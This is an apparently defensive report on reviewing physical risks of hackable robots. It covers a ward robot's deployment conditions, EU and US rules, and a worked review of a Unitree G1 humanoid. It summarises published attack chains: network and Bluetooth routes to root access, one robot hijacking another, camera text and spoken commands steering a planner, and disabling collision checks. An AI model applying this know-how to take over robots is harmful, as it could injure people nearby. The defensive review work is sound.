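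In practice, most deployment decisions will probably come with conditions. Some conditions block an attack path so that the attacker's command never reaches the robot, while others only reduce the harm once it does.

| Condition for the ward robot | Effect | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Its own network | Cuts four of the six network routes | Someone connects a laptop to both networks |
| Bluetooth off after setup | Cuts the last Bluetooth route | An update switches it back on |
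| Spoken orders off | Cuts the voice path | An update switches them back on |
| Arm limited to 0.25 metres per second | Reduces harm on every path | The main computer can rewrite the limit |
| A counter and locked gate between robot and patients | Reduces harm on every path | Staff prop the gate open |
| An attendant with a wired stop button | Reduces harm after the first movement | Another patient needs help |

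The first two conditions leave one network route open, through the vendor's cloud. The hospital can't cut it because the nurses' orders travel that way. Text in the camera's view also still reaches the planner. As long as one path stays open, cutting the others doesn't reduce the possible injury.

A speed limit works on every path, including those the reviewer missed, as long as the attacker can't change it. But even at 0.25 metres per second the arm could trap a hand or hit a face too hard, so the list also includes the gate. An attendant is the weakest of these measures and, given human reaction times, is more likely to prevent a second blow than the first.

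The written decision might be: "The robot may work for three months on its own network, with Bluetooth and spoken orders off. It delivers to the counter, and nurses carry the water from there. The ward manager checks the gate daily and the radio settings weekly." Each condition has to be something a named person can check, which rules out conditions like "Staff will remain vigilant."

### When to reopen the decision

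A new model, tool, room or group of patients changes the scope record, so the hospital has to review its decision to deploy before the change takes effect. Other events come without warning, so staff need to know beforehand what to do while they wait for the reviewer.

| Event | What the ward does at once |
|---|---|
| A condition fails, such as a gate left open | Stop the robot until someone restores the condition |
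| The robot moves or stops without explanation | Cut the power, keep people away, and preserve the logs |
| Somebody publishes an attack on this model | Compare versions that day, and stop the robot if they match and the path is open |
| The vendor installs an update unannounced | Stop the robot and repeat the tests that depend on the old version |
| The vendor ends security updates | Set a date for retiring or isolating the robot |

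The trigger in EU law is a "substantial modification". This is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer didn't plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that calls for certain new protective measures, such as a guard that requires changes to the safety control system. A hospital that makes such a change can take on the manufacturer's legal duties. The hospital's own triggers should be broader, because an update that the manufacturer planned doesn't count as a substantial modification even if it makes the robot more dangerous.

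### The EU Machinery Regulation

That definition comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, notes that a correction moved the date from 14 January. A robot that reaches the market before then comes under the old directive, which doesn't mention deliberate attacks on control systems.

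The new rules on corruption and control systems cover much of what a physical risk reviewer checks. Under Annex III, a manufacturer has to ensure that:

- connecting another device, directly or remotely, doesn't lead to a hazardous situation
- software and data that are critical to safety compliance have adequate protection against accidental and intentional corruption
- the machine can show at any time which software it needs to operate safely
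- the machine collects evidence of changes to its software or configuration, legitimate or not
- control systems can withstand, where the risks call for it, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation"
- nothing prevents the machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command

MiR's old transport robots, whose safety computer had a default password, would be hard to defend under this list. A manufacturer could argue that a particular attack was not "reasonably foreseeable", but that argument gets weaker with each published case. After the Unitree findings, it would be difficult to call a shared encryption key an unforeseeable weakness.

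The regulation has extra rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Their control systems must not make them act outside their defined task and movement space, which on the ward would rule out going to the stairwell. The scope of these rules is less clear, because a manufacturer might argue that a learned model doesn't evolve if its parameters stay fixed after installation.

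The regulation excludes machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, machines for military or police purposes, and many household appliances that other product laws cover. The rules that apply to the ward robot may therefore not apply to a robot vacuum. A buyer who takes a research humanoid out of the laboratory should ask the seller for a declaration that covers the new use.

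### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers products with digital elements, including many consumer robots that the Machinery Regulation leaves out. As adopted, it has required manufacturers since 11 September 2026 to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, with a first warning within 24 hours. The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to assess cybersecurity risks, ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and in a secure default configuration, and provide security updates during a stated support period, normally at least five years.

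The Act also covers a manufacturer's cloud service if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. The faults at DJI and Shark were in cloud services of this kind.

*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) treats the Unitree G1 and the Hookii lawnmower as products under the Act, and argues for an AI defender that runs continuously on the robot. The paper also promotes such a product, and wrongly attributes all 38 flaws from the earlier study of consumer robots to the mower, which had nine. In the paper's tests, the defender detected an intrusion on the G1 in under 8 seconds and on the mower in under 12. Those times are fast for an office network, but a robot driving at 1 metre per second could cover almost 8 metres before the first alarm, so detection can't replace a limit on what the motors may do.

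### The AI Act after the July 2026 changes

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them and changed how they apply to machinery.

| AI system | Where the high-risk rules will be | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as emotion recognition | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
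| AI in products under most other listed EU safety laws | AI Act | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery, including most robots | Machinery Regulation, through new rules from the Commission | By 2 August 2028 |

According to an explanatory memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly, the Machinery Regulation will now contain the high-risk requirements that the AI Act would have applied directly to machinery. The Commission still has to write those rules. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, as well as its rules on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents.

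Many robots may never count as high-risk. AI in a product generally falls into that category only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and if product law requires an outside body to assess the product. In July, the European Union also narrowed the definition of a safety function to exclude AI meant only for automation or convenience, though a component can still qualify if its failure endangers people. The ward robot's planner handles fetching water, while a separate safety controller protects the patients. The vendor could argue that the planner is only automation, and a reviewer could reply that a planner's mistake can put the robot in front of a patient. Until regulators or courts settle such cases, a hospital shouldn't treat "not high-risk" as a judgment of how dangerous a robot is.

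### ISO 10218 and robots that balance

Standards fill in the technical detail that laws leave open. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 adds a duty to assess cyber threats, but it deals with cybersecurity only as far as it affects the robot's safety. A physical risk review starts from the same concern. Following a standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer that follows one the EU has formally listed for this purpose is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. ISO 10218 does not cover the ward robot, because it is a service robot.

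Both the standard and the law are hard to apply to humanoids. Under the European Union's new rules, a normal stop ends by cutting power to the motors, and a humanoid without power falls over. The regulation allows the motors to stay powered where operation requires it, provided that the machine monitors and maintains the stop. It also requires machines to be stable enough not to overturn, but it doesn't specify how a walking robot should meet these requirements while an attacker controls its balance software. The standard for such robots was still a draft in June 2026.

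### Makers and operators

Nearly all of these duties fall on manufacturers. Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to follow the instructions, monitor how the systems work and assign trained people to oversee them. But the Commission doesn't have to carry Article 26 over into the Machinery Regulation. A hospital with a high-risk robot could therefore have fewer duties under AI law than one with high-risk software on a desktop computer.

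The Machinery Regulation requires logs of interventions and safety software versions for five years, and data on safety decisions made by certain autonomous machines for one year. Both are meant only for proving compliance when a national authority asks. The hospital would need the same records to investigate an unexplained movement, so the purchase contract should give it access to them.

Operators have duties under other laws. EU employers must assess the risks of work equipment, and the NIS2 directive requires many hospitals to manage cybersecurity risks. The first duty protects workers and the second concerns networks and services, so neither sets out how to protect a patient from a hijacked robot arm. A new product liability directive will help people after they have been harmed. It covers products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and makes safety-relevant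 cybersecurity requirements part of the test for whether a product is defective.

### The United States

The United States has no single federal equivalent of the Machinery Regulation or the Cyber Resilience Act. Its workplace safety law puts the main burden on employers, who must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has no dedicated robot standard, but it has applied this general duty and its machine-guarding rules to robots. ANSI/A3 R15.06, the American version of ISO 10218, is voluntary unless a contract or local rule requires it.

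Medical devices are an exception. Since 2023, manufacturers that seek approval for a connected device have had to give the Food and Drug Administration a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components. A surgical robot would normally come under that rule, but a robot that only carries water and linen probably wouldn't.

An American hospital's duty to protect its nurses may therefore be clearer than its right to demand security evidence from the robot's maker. A European hospital will soon be able to expect more from the maker, but its own duties to patients and visitors are still spread across several laws. In both places, the purchase contract is the most direct way to get the version records, notices of cloud changes and permission to test that the reviewer needs.

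## A worked review of a humanoid robot from public evidence

Suppose a university wants a Unitree G1 EDU, a humanoid robot, to greet visitors in the atrium of its main building. The scenario is hypothetical, but the robot and its flaws are real. The robot hasn't arrived yet, so the reviewer has to rely on what Unitree, security researchers and journalists have published.

Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026), which summarises an article in Tech Times, reports that universities, research institutes and independent developers bought 74% of the humanoids that Unitree sold in 2025. Most of those robots probably work among people who know to keep clear of them, but the university can't expect its visitors to know this.

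### The UniBLEed disclosure

Olivier Laflamme spent about three months looking for ways into the G1 and published the results on 27 August 2026 under the name UniBLEed. He described two flaws, either of which could give an attacker root access to the robot's Locomotion PC. According to Xakep, this onboard computer controls the motors, the camera and the speaker.

Anyone who can reach the robot over a network can exploit the first flaw, CVE-2026-76639. The robot passes network messages to its middleware without requiring a login, and its chatbot service accepts uploaded files without checking where it stores them. An attacker can use these two gaps to run a program with root access. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots*, notes that the attacker can connect by cable or through the robot's own Wi-Fi, because the G1 also works as a router.

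The second flaw, CVE-2026-76640, starts over Bluetooth. The robot answers a stranger's first message without pairing, but only Unitree's cloud can decrypt the answer. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, explains that the cloud would decrypt it for anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking who owned the robot. Decrypting it revealed the robot's secret key. With that key, Laflamme could make the robot join a Wi-Fi network he controlled, and a memory error in the Bluetooth software then gave him root access. He needed information from the network flaw to make the last step reliable, so the Bluetooth attack he demonstrated used both flaws.

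Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots and lists firmware 1.4.5 to 1.5.2 as affected, but The Hacker News cautions that his published timeline alone doesn't establish that version 1.5.1.1, which falls in that range, is affected. A reviewer who finds that version should still treat it as vulnerable. Older firmware is no safer, because INCIBE lists every G1 version up to 1.4.4 as vulnerable to UniPwn, the Bluetooth attack from 2025.

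A hijacked G1 could also attack another G1 within Bluetooth range. Laflamme's test with two robots in one room shows that the attack can spread, but not how far it would spread through a building with dozens of robots.

### Fixes and the latest statements

Unitree repaired its cloud first. Between 1 July and 6 August, it added a check that the account requesting a key belongs to the robot's owner. According to Laflamme, this stops the spreading attack in the form he demonstrated. Paganini reports that Laflamme called the work with Unitree close to ideal. That is a good sign for future vulnerability reports, but owners can't learn from it which firmware to install.

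Public information about which firmware fixes the flaws is poor. When Laflamme published, Unitree had prepared patches for most of them but hadn't said which public versions contained the patches. On 11 October, HOL, a company that tracks vulnerabilities for users of its security software, still listed no fixed version for the Bluetooth flaw, and it lists none for the network flaw. The most recent account, from Modern Robotics & A.I. on 4 December, mentions only the September firmware, 1.5.5.0, which reportedly blocks the chain of steps behind the Bluetooth attack, though Laflamme hasn't checked it.

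The reviewer should read "blocks the chain" narrowly. The Bluetooth attack needed several steps, and blocking any one of them would have stopped it, but the network flaw may still be exploitable by itself. Unitree's 2025 update for the Go2 robot dog similarly closed one route but left the vulnerable component in place.

### The scope record for the atrium

The last column separates published facts from details invented for this example.

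| Item | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | G1 EDU, hardware V1.0, firmware 1.5.2 on delivery; 1.32 metres tall, about 35 kg | Size and mass published; versions invented |
| Learned model | Voice chat service and walking software, versions unknown | Published |
| Connected services | Unitree's phone app, cloud and update server | Published |
| Operators | Two trained students per shift with a handheld controller; the robotics lab shares one owner's account | Invented |
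| People present | Up to 150 visitors, including school groups and wheelchair users | Invented |
| Site | Level stone floor, 20 by 15 metres; four steps down to a café; two exits | Invented |
| Tools and loads | Nothing in the robot's hands | Invented |
| Attackers | A visitor in radio range; someone on the robot's network; someone with the owner's account | Chosen by the reviewer |
| Decision | Whether the robot may walk among visitors on six open days; the head of estates decides by 15 January 2027 | Invented |

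The steps to the café belong in the record. The *G1 User Manual* from MYBOTSHOP, a distributor, warns that the robot's walking mode doesn't support stairs, but the robot can still fall down them. The manual also tells owners to keep untrained people from operating the robot. Visitors at an open day won't operate it on purpose, but some will talk to it and may operate it by accident.

The shared account is the entry most likely to cause trouble. Students who have left the lab may still know the password, so the third attacker could be one of them.

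### Paths before and after the fixes

| Starting position | Before July 2026 | After the cloud fix, firmware 1.5.2 | Firmware 1.5.5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor in radio range with a free Unitree account | Open | Closed, unless the visitor already has the robot's key | Reportedly closed |
| Someone on the robot's network | Open | Open | Unclear |
| Someone near the robot with the owner's account | Open | Open | Attack reportedly closed; the app's normal controls remain |

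The cloud fix helps only against people who don't yet have the key. Anyone who got it before July, for example from a robot displayed at a trade fair, may still be able to use it. Neither The Hacker News nor Paganini mentions Unitree replacing the old keys, so the university should ask the company whether it has, especially if it buys a demonstration model.

A visitor could also move from the first row of the table to the second by joining the robot's own Wi-Fi. How easy that is depends on the Wi-Fi password, which the reviewer can't check until the robot arrives. If the lab connects the robot to the campus network so it can look up room numbers, many more people might be able to reach it. For firmware 1.5.2, the reviewer rates the feasibility of the network route "high" because an attacker needs no login and the method is public. The Bluetooth route was also "high" before July and is now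 "low" for a visitor without the key.

The reviewer adds another path, from any voice in the atrium to the robot's chat service. The robot has four microphones, and it can't greet people without listening to them. Researchers have made a Unitree Go2 walk by reading instructions aloud into its app, but whether speech can make a G1 EDU walk depends on how the lab connects the chat service to the walking software. The reviewer marks this path as missing.

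### From root access to an injury

| Link | Standing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The robot answers a stranger over Bluetooth without pairing | Observed | Laflamme's tests |
| An attacker gets root access to the Locomotion PC | Observed | Laflamme's tests on four robots |
| One hijacked G1 takes over another | Observed | Two robots in one room |
| Root access lets the attacker move the robot | Inferred | That computer controls the motors |
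| The attacker can switch off collision detection | Inferred | Laflamme lists it among the possible consequences |
| The robot walks into a visitor or falls on one | Inferred | Its published speed and mass |
| Limits in the motor drives hold during an attack | Missing | No published test |
| The handheld stop works during an attack | Missing | It works in debug mode, but nobody has reported testing it against an intruder |
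| Firmware 1.5.5.0 repairs both flaws | Missing | Laflamme hasn't checked it |

The Hacker News, Xakep and Paganini all describe root access, but none reports a test in which a hijacked G1 walked or hit anything. Root access still strongly suggests that an attacker could move the robot, because the Locomotion PC sends commands to the motors. That inference would fail if a separate controller rejected dangerous commands.

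The link about collision detection has weaker support. Paganini quotes Laflamme as saying an attacker could "disable collision detection and other safety checks". Laflamme knows the software well, so his opinion is some evidence. If he is right, the checks run on a computer the attacker already controls, and a reviewer can't rely on them.

### Looking for a limit that survives

The reviewer next checks whether anything might still stop a hijacked G1, starting with the motors. The *G1 Brochure* (2025) lists a maximum knee torque of 90 newton-metres, and Dezeen's *Unitree G1 Robot* quotes a Unitree figure of 120 for the strongest joint. These are the torques the motors can deliver, not safety limits. The thigh and calf together are 0.6 metres long. If the calf is half of that, 90 newton-metres at the knee produces a push of about 300 newtons at the foot, more than twice the force limit for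 a trapped chest. The motor drives may have lower torque limits, but the reviewer has found no published evidence of them.

The G1's emergency stop is a button combination on its handheld controller. It puts the joints into damping mode, in which they resist movement but no longer hold the robot up. The stop still works in debug mode, which suggests it doesn't depend entirely on the normal walking software. But the signal may pass through the Locomotion PC on its way to the motors, and an intruder on that PC might be able to discard it.

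Some other humanoids have a second way to stop them. UBTECH tells owners of one of its robots to press a button on the remote control and, if that fails, to press another on the robot's back that cuts the power. The university should find out whether its G1 EDU has anything similar. Even if it does, someone might have to come within reach of an out-of-control robot to use it. NExT Lab's *Operational Health & Safety*, a set of rules for a robot dog at the University of Melbourne, forbids staff to try to restrain it physically.

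The robot's own lidar-based stop, which the Siemens team left out of its safety case, also doesn't prove that any limit on the robot would hold against an attacker with root access. The reviewer therefore assumes that such an attacker can defeat them all.

### A 35 kg robot falling over

The toppling formula from the harm estimates needs the robot's mass and the drop in its centre of gravity. The brochure gives a mass of about 35 kg with the battery, a height of 1.32 metres and a depth of 0.2 metres. The reviewer assumes that the centre of gravity is 0.7 metres above the floor when the robot stands, slightly more than half its height, and 0.1 metres when it lies flat. This gives

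E = 35 × 9.8 × (0.7 − 0.1) ≈ 206 joules,

almost nine times the energy of the ward robot's arm at full speed.

The robot's weight and the height of its centre of gravity are both uncertain. Laflamme puts the weight at about 90 pounds, or 41 kg, which would raise the result to 240 joules. Also varying the height of the standing centre of gravity by 10 centimetres either way gives a range of about 170 to 280 joules. The university could weigh the robot to narrow the range, but the decision would be the same at either end.

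The G1 is about as tall as a nine-year-old, so its head is level with the faces of many children and wheelchair users. If it fell like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 6 metres per second, though probably more slowly if its knees bent. It weighs about 340 newtons, roughly two and a half times the force limit for a trapped chest, so a child pinned underneath might need an adult to lift it off.

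The robot could also walk into someone. Dezeen quotes Unitree as saying the robot can trot at more than 2 metres per second. At that speed, with half the robot's mass as its effective mass, the contact formula gives a force of about 1,100 newtons on an adult's chest, four times the limit for a brief blow. The formula is meant for robot arms, so this figure is only rough. The reviewer records the severity as "serious injury not ruled out".

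Owners commonly rely on distance to keep people safe. NExT Lab asks people to stay at least 2 metres from its robot dog. According to ETV Bharat's *Unitree's New 'Kung Fu Robot' Wants To Protect Users From Danger* (2026), Unitree tells customers to stay 2 to 3 metres from the H2-X, whose base model is a 70 kg humanoid. These distances are sensible for accidents, since a G1 that topples on the spot reaches about 1.3 metres, or perhaps 1.6 with an arm stretched above its head. But a hijacked G1 could cover 2 metres in a second, so marking the distance with a line on the floor wouldn't protect anyone from it.

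### The decision and its conditions

The reviewer recommends that the robot should not walk among visitors. It may greet them on the six open days from inside a pen with rigid transparent walls, on these conditions:

- **Walls.** They are 1.8 metres high, above the robot's estimated reach, and bolted to the floor. Before the first open day, the estates team checks that they withstand a 41 kg weight moving at 2 metres per second.
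- **Position.** The pen stands clear of both exits and the café steps.
- **Entry.** Nobody goes in unless the robot is lying down with its power off. An operator may switch it on but has to leave before it stands up.
- **Firmware.** The lab installs 1.5.5.0 or later directly from Unitree and records the version.
- **Networks.** The robot joins no campus network. The lab covers its cable sockets and changes the password of its own Wi-Fi.
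- **Account.** One named person holds the owner's account, with a new password.
- **Other robots.** The lab keeps its other Unitree robots switched off during the open days.

Only the first three conditions protect people against every attack path, including undiscovered ones. The walls also protect visitors if the robot trips. Humanoid Guide likewise reports that separating the robot's network reduces exposure but doesn't fix its authentication design.

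The firmware condition is weaker than it looks. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes a flaw that let an outsider alter Unitree's firmware updates in a way that a robot would still accept as genuine. The flaw appeared to affect every robot Unitree was selling in February 2026, so the lab should accept firmware only from Unitree. An intruder with root access could also make the robot report a false version number.

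Even with the walls, a hijacked robot could film the visitors and record their conversations. Someone else at the university has to judge that privacy risk.

A refusal would be hard to justify, because the university can easily maintain a walled pen for six days. A delay isn't necessary either, because none of the missing facts could make the pen unsafe for visitors. The main drawback is that visitors can't shake the robot's hand, which may well be what the university wanted most.

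### Missing facts that could change the decision

The university would prefer a rope to a wall, and a rope could be enough if an operator could reliably stop a hijacked robot before it reached anyone. In Siemens' test cell, a G1 EDU took up to about 1.1 seconds to stop. If the operator needed another half second to react, a robot moving at 2 metres per second would travel 3.2 metres before stopping, and it could then fall another 1.6 metres forward. The rope would therefore have to be about 5 metres from the robot. If the robot stood in the middle of the atrium, this would still leave a strip 2.5 metres wide on each side. Whether this is acceptable depends on three missing facts.

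To find out whether the stop works during an attack, the university can first ask Unitree which parts of the robot the stop signal passes through. A tester can then hang the robot from a frame with its feet off the floor and nobody within reach. The tester uses root access to run a program that slowly swings one leg and tries to block the stop signal, and an operator then presses the stop. If the leg keeps swinging, the university keeps the wall in place. The tester can use the same set-up to check whether the motor drives enforce a torque limit that root access can't change.

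Unitree could confirm in a letter whether firmware 1.5.5.0 repairs both flaws, naming both CVE numbers and the fixed version. An authorised tester should then repeat both attacks in a closed room, first on firmware 1.5.2 to show that the test works, and then on 1.5.5.0. If either attack still succeeds, the university shouldn't use the rope, because the operator's reactions would be the only protection. Even if both fail, the rope still needs a working stop, since researchers could find another flaw.

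Once the robot arrives, a student with a phone can check in ten minutes whether visitors can join its Wi-Fi. If the lab can switch the Wi-Fi off and the robot still does its job, a visitor would need a cable to exploit the network flaw, so fixing the flaw would matter much less.

The first fact matters most, and the university can get it only from Unitree or by testing a real robot. The university should build the pen if it doesn't have that fact by 15 January.

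### What the CVSS scores would have suggested

INCIBE's entries for the two flaws give these scores.

| Flaw | CVSS 4.0 | CVSS 3.x | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-76639, over a network | 8.7 | 8.8 | High |
| CVE-2026-76640, over Bluetooth | 7.7 | 7.5 | High |

A university that looked only at the scores would probably fix both flaws soon, starting with the network one. It might install firmware 1.5.5.0, mark both flaws as closed, and let the robot walk among the visitors. Updating is right, but neither score depends on the robot's weight or on who is standing next to it, so the scores give no reason to put up a wall.

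The order of the scores is also unreliable for this site. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 Unauthenticated RCE via DDS Bridge and Path Traversal*, on the network flaw, and *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack*, on the Bluetooth flaw, list the same scoring inputs, except that the Bluetooth attack is rated as more complex. ("RCE" stands for remote code execution, which means an outsider can run programs on the robot.) But before July, a visitor could use the Bluetooth attack without access to any of the robot's networks, so it was arguably the more dangerous one in the atrium. After the cloud fix, the network flaw became the easier one to exploit. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), published on 27 August, still describes the Bluetooth attack as needing no credentials, although by then an attacker needed the robot's key or its owner's account.

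VulnCheck also scored both flaws as having no effect on anything beyond the robot, even though Laflamme had used one G1 to attack another. The university could add its own environmental input for a predictable injury. This would raise the network flaw's score from 8.7 to 9.7, because its base inputs are the same as those in the ward robot's example. If the university then built the pen, the wall would protect visitors and an injury would no longer be predictable. The score would fall by only one point, back to 8.7, which still rates as "high".
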